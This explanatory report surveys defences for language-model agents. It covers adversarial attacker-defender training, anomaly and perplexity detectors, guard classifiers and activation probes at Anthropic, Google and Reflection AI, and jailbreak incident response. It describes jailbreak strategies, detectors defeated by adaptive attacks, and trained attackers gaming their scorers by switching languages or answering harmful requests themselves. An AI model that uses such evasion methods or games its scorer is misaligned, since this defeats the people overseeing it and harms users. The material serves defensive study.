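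MAGIC reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 70.1% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, and Wen and colleagues measured 44.2% for Self-RedTeam. When they kept MAGIC's attacker fixed and trained only the defender, the rate was even lower, at 12.7%, but that defender was too cautious. It answered 81.2% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 94.5% for the defender trained with the full method. In this experiment, continuing to train the attacker made the defender more useful but not more resistant to attack.

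Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, also use separate models, and train them with an algorithm called GRPO. It runs several attempts at the same goal and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attacks succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from them.

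Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first, then switch between training the defender and the attacker every ten steps. They also mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers to discourage blanket refusals.

The table shows their comparison of defenders based on Qwen2.5-7B. AdvGame also uses separate models. The "harmless requests" are again ones that sound dangerous.

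| Training | Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | Successful attacks, Do Anything Now | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 39.3% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 36.6% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 8.5% | 10.3% | 81.2% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 21.2% | 24.0% | 93.6% |

AdvGame resists the most attacks, but the GRPO defenders answer many more harmless requests. The larger GRPO attacker also produced a more resistant defender. These results do not settle which design is best, partly because papers report different results for the same method. Liu and colleagues report that this model, when trained with Self-RedTeam, answered 96.0% of the harmless requests, while Wen and colleagues report 90.4% and Bullwinkel and colleagues 82.8%. The first figure is slightly better than the untrained model's, and the other two are worse. Different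 versions of the trained model or different scoring methods may explain the differences.

### Repetitive attacks and cycles

OpenAI noted in earlier research that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. Reinforcement learning can make repetition worse because it strengthens whatever already succeeds. If role-play works 60% of the time and every other strategy works 20%, the attacker will use role-play more and have fewer chances to improve at the others.

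Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% with self-play. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker settled on a few approaches even with self-play, and that two techniques for varying its wording did not fix this. They suspect that these narrow attacks explain why their defender did poorly on Do Anything Now jailbreaks. They suggest rewarding new strategies instead of new wording, or adding jailbreaks from other sources to the defender's training.

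The two models can also keep adapting to each other in a cycle that leaves the agent no safer. The shop's attacker might pose as a manager until the agent learns to distrust managers, then switch to fake emergencies. If learning about emergencies makes the agent forget about managers, the attacker can pose as a manager again.

Developers can check for cycling by saving copies of both models during training and testing each attacker against each defender. Wallace and colleagues found that later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender. Wen and colleagues ran a similar check with 320 harmful requests. Their attacker improved at first, then progressed more slowly as the defender adapted. Neither result suggests a cycle. Keeping old opponents in training is a sensible precaution, since it penalises a model for forgetting how to handle them.

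### Fooling the scorer

Both models learn to do what the scorer rewards, which may differ from what the developer wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker sometimes answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the defender to do it. The researchers also had to stop the defender from evading the scorer by switching languages, so their program gives the defender no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are from non-Latin alphabets.

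Some of OpenAI's attacker models exploited ambiguous rules. In one test, the developer's instructions banned unusual symbols, so the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The scoring program counted the Chinese characters as banned symbols, although a person probably would have found the reply harmless.

A defender can also look safer than it is if the same scorer judges it in training and in the final test. Wen and colleagues used the guard classifier Qwen3Guard for both, and reported that the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 36.5% to 2.3% on the WildGuardTest benchmark. They also ran search programs against the defender, with GPT-4o as the judge. TAP, the search that did best against Gemini, still succeeded 35.6% of the time, down from 63.8%. This second test is more convincing because the defender was not trained on GPT-4o's scores. The attacks were also different, however,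 so the change of judge may explain little of the gap between the two results.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar check by training with Qwen3Guard and testing with WildGuard. Most safety scores improved, which is evidence against simple overfitting to Qwen3Guard, although the two classifiers may make some of the same errors.

### Keeping a strong attacker safe

A good attacker can harm systems other than the one it was built to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 14B attacker succeeded on about 90% of harmful goals against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and on 82% to 93% against three models it had never trained against. Removing a model's refusals alone produced a much worse attacker, so the training had taught the 14B model attack skills that others might want to steal.

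OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. According to The Next Web, Chris Choquette-Choo, one of GPT-Red's developers, told MIT Technology Review that training such an attacker isn't trivial. This is probably true of an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, but the academic experiments used small open models, so groups with modest budgets could repeat them.

GPT-Red has also found attacks that could spread like computer worms. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents in OpenAI's simulations copied an injection into their own emails and files. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks.

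If the shop trains an attacker, it should run the attacker only against a copy of its agent that can't send real emails or issue real refunds. It should also protect the record of successful attacks as carefully as the attacker itself, since a thief could use those attacks without training a model.

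## Detecting inputs and behaviour that look abnormal

Some attacks succeed even against a well-trained model, so many developers also run a separate program that monitors the model in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. One such program is a guard classifier, which is trained on examples of attacks and of harmless use and flags whatever resembles the attacks. Another is an anomaly detector, which is trained only on normal use and flags anything that differs from it.

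Suppose the shop trains a guard classifier on emails that tried to obtain false refunds. The classifier will probably recognise the next such email even if the wording is new, but it may miss the first email that tries to make the agent reveal a list of addresses. An anomaly detector uses records of the agent's normal behaviour instead of examples of attacks, so the shop doesn't have to predict either attack. If the agent normally looks up one address per conversation, the detector might flag a conversation in which it looks up 300.

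This kind of detector measures how unusual something is, but the shop wants to know whether it is hostile. A company sending gifts to 300 employees could also make the agent look up 300 addresses, and a thief who asks for one small refund looks like any other customer.

*Contribuciones a la Seguridad del Aprendizaje Automático* (Naveiro Flores, 2020), a thesis on the security of machine learning, classifies anomaly detection in computer networks as a reactive defence because it limits the effects of an attack instead of preventing it. But the defender builds the detector before seeing the attack, so the design is anticipatory even though the detector acts only once an attack has begun.

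### Building a detector

1. Choose what to watch.
2. Collect records of normal use and fit a model to them.
3. Score some normal cases that you kept out of the fitting, and set a threshold that few of them exceed.
4. Decide what happens when a case exceeds the threshold.
5. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as honest use changes.

For the shop's agent, the choices in step 1 might look like this:

| What to watch | A possible sign of attack | A harmless case that looks similar |
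|---|---|---|
| Input text | A string of gibberish at the end of an email | Computer code or a long web address |
| Internal activations | A pattern that ordinary requests seldom produce | A new topic, or a much longer document |
| Outputs | A reply full of addresses | A delivery list for a corporate customer |
| Tool calls | A refund straight after the agent reads an outside document | A genuine complaint sent as an attachment |
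| Sequences of queries | Hundreds of slight variations on one message | A customer resending a form that keeps failing |

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Only someone who runs the model can monitor them, so a shop that rents its model from a developer would have to rely on the other four.

The right threshold in step 3 depends on how many decisions the system makes. Naveiro Flores's system predicts a range for the next reading from a network device, and the range should contain 95% of normal readings. If there is a reading from each device every half hour and every reading outside the range triggers an alarm, even a perfect model of normal traffic would produce about 2.4 false alarms a day per device, or 2,400 a day for 1,000 devices.

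False positives accumulate over long conversations. If a detector checks 100 steps of a conversation and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it will interrupt 63% of harmless conversations, assuming independent errors. To interrupt only 5%, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.05% per step.

An alarm can block the request, send it to a person for approval, pass it to a detector that uses more compute, or just make a record. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes software that supports two of these arrangements for detectors that read activations. An inline detector makes the model wait and can stop a reply before the next word appears. An asynchronous detector runs alongside the model without delaying it. The operator of an inline detector must also decide whether it should fail open, which lets the reply through, or fail closed, which stops it, if the detector takes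 too long. The shop would probably want refunds to fail closed and questions about opening hours to fail open.

The detector needs recalibrating because honest customers' behaviour changes too. Refund requests jump after Christmas, and a detector fitted in November would flag the rise in early January as an attack. But attackers can exploit automatic updating, as with the face-recognition login that learned an attacker's face from a series of gradually changing fakes. The shop should have someone check at least a sample of new records before the detector learns from them.

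### A distance that accounts for features varying together

A detector must measure how far a case is from normal. Ordinary distance from the average works badly when features rise and fall together. Suppose the shop records how many messages each customer sends and how many times the agent uses a tool. Both counts average 6, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 2. Longer conversations usually involve more tool use, and the correlation between the two counts is 0.8, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

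The Mahalanobis distance, D, takes this relationship into account:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

- x is the list of a case's features, and μ (mu) is the list of their averages.
- Σ (sigma) is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Σ⁻¹ is its inverse.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the whole product is a single number.

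With only two features, the formula becomes

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation, and a and b are the features' distances from their averages, counted in standard deviations.

| Conversation | Messages | Tool uses | a | b | Ordinary distance | D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long complaint | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| Short but busy | 4 | 8 | −1 | 1 | 2.8 | 10.0 |

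The short conversation is closer to the average by ordinary distance but much further away by Mahalanobis distance, because the agent made twice as many tool calls as the customer sent messages. If the two features jointly follow a bell curve, 1% of normal conversations have a D² above 9.2. A threshold there would flag the short conversation and pass the long one, even though the short one could be harmless, since the customer may have asked the agent to track eight parcels. Real data rarely fit a bell curve this well, so it is safer to set the threshold using held-out conversations than the formula.

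*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applies this distance to image classifiers, using the network's internal features in place of messages and tool uses. It averages the features for each class of image and treats a new image as suspect if it is far from even the nearest average. *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which concerns medical images, turns the distance into a confidence score and accepts an image if the score reaches a threshold.

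### Perplexity filters

For text, a common measure of strangeness is perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a passage hard to predict. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula:

PPL(W) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log Pr(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

W is a passage of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pr is the probability the model gave each token based on the tokens before it, and Σ sums over all the tokens. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

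A perplexity filter blocks any input whose perplexity is above a threshold. It is suited to stopping attacks in which a search program adds strings of gibberish to a prompt. But a long email can hide such a string. If 180 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 20 gibberish tokens have a perplexity of 3,000, the whole email has a perplexity of about 33. A windowed filter, which scores short stretches separately, would find the high-perplexity stretch.

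In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's researchers found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against Beam Search's random fragments but poorly against Actor Critic's readable sentences. They also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics can cause false alarms. Even a typing error can raise perplexity sharply. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), doubling the final "d" in "This film is good" raises its perplexity from 137 to 1,045.

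Attackers can also search for text that is both effective and fluent. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), attacks optimised partly for low perplexity almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed filter. Putting more weight on fluency made the attacks stop working. The search programs of 2023 had this limit, but a person or a language model writing attacks can easily produce fluent text.

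Perplexity may be more useful where normal text is repetitive. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) trains a language model on computer activity logs, then flags entries that the model predicts poorly from earlier ones. The method assumes that attacks change the vocabulary, syntax or order of the entries, so it might miss an intruder who uses only the commands an administrator would use, in a plausible order.

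### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are attacks. The company's detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The detector classifies 99% of the requests correctly, but only 95 of its 10,094 alarms (0.94%) are real attacks. Checking every alarm would take 336 hours at two minutes each. Blocking the flagged requests automatically would turn away about 10,000 honest users to stop 95 attacks. That might be worth it if each attacker wanted help with a biological weapon, but hardly if each wanted a $20 refund.

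Catching more attacks would barely help. If the detector caught all 100, the share of alarms that were real would rise to only 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so almost half of the alarms would be real.

The company could also send every alarm to a second detector with the same error rates. If the detectors' mistakes were independent, both would flag about 90 attacks and 100 harmless requests. But detectors trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

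### The experience of network security

Researchers had been trying to find intruders in computer networks with anomaly detection since the 1980s. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few operators used it. Most relied on systems that looked for the signatures of known attacks, although machine learning had done well in product recommendation and spam filtering.

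"Outside the Closed World: On Using Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection" argued that machine learning was better at recognising things similar to past examples than at finding something new. Mistakes are also more serious in security. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but an analyst has to investigate a false alarm, and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Network traffic varies so much from hour to hour that harmless oddities are common. An operator who gets an alarm learns only that something is unusual, not what it means or what to do about it. Good test data were also scarce, because companies rarely share records of their traffic.

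Sommer and Paxson advised researchers working on anomaly detection to target a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to find out why a detector flags what it flags. The shop can follow this advice more easily than the operator of a large network can, because the shop's agent does only a few things and a sudden run of refunds is easy to define and interpret. Normal use is much harder to define for a general chatbot, which people use for poetry, tax returns and computer code.

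### Ten defeated detectors

These difficulties can arise even when the attacker doesn't try to look normal. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied attackers who do try. Researchers had struggled to build image classifiers that gave the right answer on altered images, and many had turned to detecting the alterations, which seemed easier. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated all ten.

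Some detectors failed against attacks that were not designed to evade them. One took input from the internal layers of an image classifier and caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, also not designed to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

Another detector worked on handwritten digits because of an accident of the dataset. Each digit sat in the centre of a larger frame, so the pixels at the edge were nearly always exactly zero. Attacks usually changed those pixels slightly, and the detector picked up the changes. On colour photographs, which have no blank border, it found no difference between attacked and natural images. An attacker who knew about the detector could also evade it by not changing the features it relied on.

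Another detector scored each image by how close its internal features were to those of training images with the same label. On colour photographs, the attacked version scored as more normal than the original 80% of the time. This may be because an attack that pushes a photograph firmly into the wrong class also makes it look typical of that class, which would make a detector that looks for unusual features useless.

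The strongest detector ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. Carlini and Wagner's first attack aimed at this detector failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They then rewrote the attack's objective, and 98% got through. The changes to the colour photographs had to be about five times larger than before, but were still invisible to people. Had the testing stopped after the first attempt, the detector might have been called fairly robust. Attackers have since beaten prompt-injection detectors in the same way, by aiming at the detector as well as the model.

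Carlini and Wagner recommend that researchers report, at a minimum, the share of attacks a detector catches at a 1% false-positive rate. This makes detectors easier to compare, but the operator of a service with a million requests a day needs to know the share caught at a far lower false-positive rate.

### How detection relates to classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector could, in principle, build a robust classifier for attacks half as large. This proof is a reason to doubt detectors with very good results.

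Suppose a photograph of a cat has colour values from 0 to 255, and an attacker may change each value by up to 8. The detector is a classifier that can also refuse to answer. It labels the original correctly and, for every altered version, either says "cat" or refuses. A classifier that never refuses can then handle changes of up to 4 as follows:

1. Run the detector on the altered photograph. If it gives a label, use that label.
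2. If it refuses, search all the images within 4 of the altered photograph for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives that image.

The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts the original, which is within 4 of the altered photograph. Every image in the search is within 4 + 4 = 8 of the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the answer must be "cat".

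This gives a quick way to check a detector's results. One detector of altered colour photographs had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9, by a measure that combines the changes to all the pixels. If this were true, a classifier could reach 75% against changes of size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For the Mahalanobis detector, one of the 12, the implied accuracy was at least 81%, while the best classifier had 59%. The main reason for these implausible results was that most of the researchers had tested only fixed attacks. Stronger attacks had already defeated some of the detectors.

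The theorem does not prove these claims false. The classifier it describes could never run in practice, because a small photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has more than 10²⁹⁰⁰ versions within 4 of it. Unlimited computing might make robust classification much easier, and a good detector would then be less surprising. Tramèr doubts that it would help this much, because existing evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by training data than by computing power.

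The proof also needs a measure of distance in which two changes of size 4 never add up to more than 8. Tramèr notes that the usual way of measuring a sticker or patch on an image doesn't meet this requirement. Prompt injections and jailbreaks have no obvious measure that does either, so the theorem has little direct bearing on language models. It also applies to attackers who search for the worst possible change, and a detector that fails against them may still catch many people who copy old attacks from the internet.

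### Guard classifiers at Anthropic

The main detectors that AI companies describe using on their language models are guard classifiers, which are trained to detect specific kinds of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version. The developers wrote rules defining harmful and allowed content, used language models to generate training examples from them, and trained one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples.

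The two classifiers were vulnerable because each checked only half of the exchange. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers scattered a harmful request through a benign document, or had the model answer in code words that made sense only alongside the question. The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply in the context of the request. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

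An activation probe reduces the computation needed for monitoring. It is a very small classifier that reads the activations the model has already computed. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In Anthropic's final system, a probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then classifies those exchanges using a weighted average of the two scores.

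| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | Serious jailbreaks found | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the saving in compute, since the probe sent only about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The refusal rate was also low, at 0.05%, or 500 per million requests, though Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of these were real attacks. They contrast this rate with the 2025 paper's 0.38%. Their table shows a smaller improvement over their own version of the older system, and the new system's rate is slightly higher than those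 of the two systems in between.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable as the one before it, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding no more than one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. In 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

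### Probes at Google and Reflection AI

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini. The table compares an ordinary linear probe, the probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a guard.

| Type of request | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
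|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary coding | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests disguised as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

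The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a very long prompt because it averaged its score over the whole text, and one harmful sentence hardly affects an average over several hundred thousand tokens. The selected probe uses the highest score from any ten-token stretch, much like the windowed perplexity filter. It cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language model. Sending the 8% of cases with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

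Kramár and colleagues chose each threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. They gave a false alarm on a security question less than half the weight of a missed attack, so a computer security student will see more refusals than a novelist. Even a false alarm rate of 0.7% produces 7,000 false alarms per million ordinary requests. They also say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

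*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, and it learned from over a million passages that language models had labelled as harmful or harmless. It caught 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work sessions, while Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model, caught 72.7%. For this comparison, the researchers set the thresholds so that each detector would flag at most 5% of a set of harmless sessions.

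With the same settings, the probe's false-positive rate depended heavily on the type of traffic. It flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the main test and 5.73% of single questions about security, but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. A company that measured the rate on one kind of traffic and deployed the probe on another could misjudge it by a factor of ten, so recalibration has to use the company's own traffic.

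Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks that had succeeded against Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The improvement was smaller when measured by harmful goals. Attackers had reached 77 of 88 goals and could still reach 16 without triggering the probe. These were static attacks, because the attacking program had never been run against the probe.

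Running the probe on its own graphics chip slowed the model's output by 0.6% with 64 users at once. When the probe shared a chip with the model, output slowed by 4.8%, and the typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The probe takes little computation, but users still have to wait for its score.

### Anomalies in how a model reaches its answer

These probes learn from labelled examples of harm, so they are not anomaly detectors. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for departures from normal in a model's internals. An input and its answer may look ordinary even though the model reached the answer in an unusual way, for example because poisoned training data taught it to respond to a secret trigger. A detector fitted to the model's normal internal workings might flag this without any examples of the trigger.

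*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tests anomaly detectors on models trained to make systematic errors when a prompt mentions someone called Bob. The researchers fitted the detectors to the models' activations on trusted prompts. In some versions, they added attributions, which estimate how much each internal part contributed to the answer. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. A defender would therefore need to know in advance which detector suits a given model, which is hard to find out without examples of the behaviour the detector is supposed to discover.

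## Responding to an attack seen in use

A detector alarm or a customer complaint may be the first sign that an attack has worked. The defender then has to stop the harm quickly and repair the weakness well enough that a slightly different version of the attack won't work. The fastest way to stop the harm is often a poor repair, so it helps to treat the two as separate jobs.

### From the first alarm to the repair

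Suppose the shop's accountant finds refunds for orders that don't exist. The agent had read an email attachment that posed as a notice from the returns department. The shop could respond as follows:

1. Confirm the attack. The shop checks that the refunds went out and that nobody was entitled to them. It saves the emails, the agent's tool calls and the exact version of the model, then searches older records for similar cases.
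2. Contain it. Until a repair is ready, a person approves every refund, or the agent stops reading attachments. Honest customers will have to wait longer, but the shop can make this change in minutes.
3. Reproduce it on a copy of the agent that can't issue real refunds. The shop should run it perhaps 20 times and record the success rate.
4. Find the class it belongs to. Engineers change one feature of the attack at a time. If it works in any wording but fails when the notice no longer claims to come from the returns department, the weakness is that the agent trusts false claims of authority.
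5. Generate variants with other wordings, languages and claimed senders. Some should arrive through the order notes or ask for an address instead of a refund. The shop sets a portion aside for testing.
6. Repair the weakness. The shop can train the agent or a guard classifier on the variants. Here it should also make the refund software check that the order exists.
7. Check honest use, including real notices from the returns department and genuine complaints with attachments.
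8. Release the repair, lift the temporary limits and watch for new versions of the attack.
9. Keep the original attack and its variants, and run them against every later version of the agent.

An attack that almost works deserves investigation too. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied records of attacks made in 2023 and 2024 in the online game Tensor Trust. Each player wrote instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account and tried to trick the models guarding other accounts. Sometimes a model began to grant access but added other words, so the game counted the attack as a failure. After 58% of these near-misses, the same attacker broke in within an hour, almost always with a different text. If the shop's agent starts a false refund and then cancels it, the shop may not have long to act.

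The saved record needs protection because it contains a working attack. After an attack beat a player in the game, the player used it against somebody else within a week in 10.0% of cases. The rate was only 0.03% for comparable attacks that were circulating but had never reached the player. The game rewarded players for attacking, so a company's customers would probably reuse attacks much less often. Still, Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether incident reports could describe the technique without including the full text of the attack. The shop could send such a description to its business partners and restrict the original email to the engineers who need it.

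### Patching an input or repairing a class

The shop could block the sentence that the attacker used, but this patches only one input and may help only for a short time. A repair for the whole class of attack has to work when the attacker rewords the sentence, and ideally when the false notice arrives by another route.

In the online game Tensor Trust, many players changed their defences after a break-in, usually by rewriting the model's instructions. Chen and colleagues measured how much less often later attacks succeeded, then subtracted any change in how often the same attacks beat other players over the same period. They repeated this for attacks with different degrees of similarity to the one used in the break-in, measured by the five-character strings the texts shared.

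| Later attacks counted | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| The same text | 47.4 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.8 | 37.8 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.6 | 24.5 points |
| Similarity of at least 0.5 | 16.5 points |

The benefit shrank as the definition widened to include less similar texts. Even the least similar texts in the table were near copies, so an attack using the same trick in entirely new words might have gained the attacker more. However, the rows come from partly different sets of break-ins, and the defenders were players writing instructions for models that are now old.

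Many players also failed to stop the original attack. Across all recorded attempts, its success rate fell from 86% before the change to 36% after it. Players who returned to the game within a week of a break-in tried the attack, or a near copy, on their own defence after only 42% of those break-ins. In the other cases, doing so would have shown them whether their repair worked.

Stopping the original attack isn't enough. In an experiment on ordinary software, *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found that an attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which a defender had changed the code. In one round, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the repair and got around it. The rounds were parts of continuing contests, so they weren't 117 independent trials. People attacking a chatbot usually can't read its repairs, which should make their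 work harder, but they can still try new inputs and see how it responds.

### Learning from one example of a jailbreak

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. It tested the language models GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. A guard classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked each input before the model received it.

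For each of six attack strategies, the researchers tested the repaired system on new harmful requests that used the same version of the strategy, and on an altered version that the defence had not seen.

| Strategy | How it works | What the altered version changed |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps revising a request until it works | It translated or misspelled some words and added random characters |
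| ReNeLLM | The request sits inside a writing or programming task | The task was to complete a paragraph instead of a table or program |
| Skeleton Key | The user asks for a warning in place of a refusal | The user also dictated how the answer should begin |
| Many-shot | The prompt contains many examples of harmful answers | It contained more examples |
| Crescendo | The conversation approaches a forbidden subject gradually | The user's messages were in code |
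| Cipher | The request is in code | Morse code replaced simpler codes |

Peng and colleagues then gave another language model one successful attack at a time. It summarised the strategy and wrote a similar attack aimed at a different harmful goal. They generated 1,000 variants per strategy this way and used them in five repair methods:

- Guard fine-tuning trained the guard classifier further on the attacks and on harmless requests.
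- Regex had a language model write text patterns that matched the attacks, and blocked any input that fitted one.
- Embedding converted each input into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a simple classifier on those lists.
- Guard few-shot showed the guard the five known attacks most similar to the new input.
- Defense prompt added a reminder to the user's message to help the model resist the attack.

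Guard fine-tuning worked best. With one observed example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on altered versions. For every 1,000 attacks of each kind that succeeded before fine-tuning, about 4 using the same strategies and 64 using altered versions would still succeed.

Regex and Embedding generalised worst. Regex was very good at blocking attacks of the kind it had seen, which makes it attractive to a team that must respond quickly. It probably did worse on the altered attacks because misspelling a word or switching to another code removes the strings that a pattern matches.

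Much of guard fine-tuning's success came from the variants. When the researchers trained the guard on repeated copies of the single observed example, 12% of attacks succeeded across both test sets. When they used the full set of variants, about 1.3% did. Some variants were faulty, though. One cipher attack decoded to a harmless question about how to ensure secure access to a network. A developer should check variants before training on them, because a batch of harmless requests labelled as attacks could train the guard to block honest users.

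All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. The increase was smallest for guard fine-tuning, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same as before. But the harmless requests for both training and testing came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations from which automatic filters had removed inappropriate content. The small increase is therefore encouraging for ordinary users, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would treat a nurse whose question about overdoses might look like an attack.

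Peng and colleagues also chose the six alterations themselves, whereas an adaptive attacker would choose alterations to get around the repair. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works might design new strategies against it, so the 93.6% result may not hold beyond these six alterations.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a jailbreak succeeds 50 times a day. The developer takes three days to notice it and one more to repair the system. The number of successes before the repair is

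50 × (3 + 1) = 200

If attackers then switch to an altered version and keep trying as often as before, a 93.6% reduction leaves

50 × (1 − 0.936) = 3.2 successes a day

Over the 30 days from the first attack, there are 200 + 26 × 3.2, or about 283, successes, compared with 1,500 if the developer had done nothing. About 70% of the 283 happen before the repair, and three-quarters of those are due to the delay in noticing the attack.

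Noticing the attack a day sooner would prevent about 47 successes, as many as the repaired system lets through in two weeks. Containing the attack as soon as someone notices it would prevent the 50 successes on the fourth day, if the temporary limit stopped them all. For this developer, better monitoring is worth more at first than a slightly better repair.

If somebody publishes the jailbreak and successful attacks double each day, the first four days bring 50 + 100 + 200 + 400 = 750 of them. Without a repair, the fifth day would bring 800. A repair that stops 93.6% of these leaves about 51, roughly as many as on the first day, and that number will grow again if attempts keep doubling.

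### Faster repairs in a working product

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates most of this work for a guard classifier sold by the security company Sangfor. People confirm each new threat and collect at least 30 examples. Language models then generate about 4,000 training messages, half harmful and half harmless, and check their labels. For a new kind of harmful request, all the harmless messages are about the same subject as the attacks. For example, when the threat was help with gambling, the harmless messages included advice against it.

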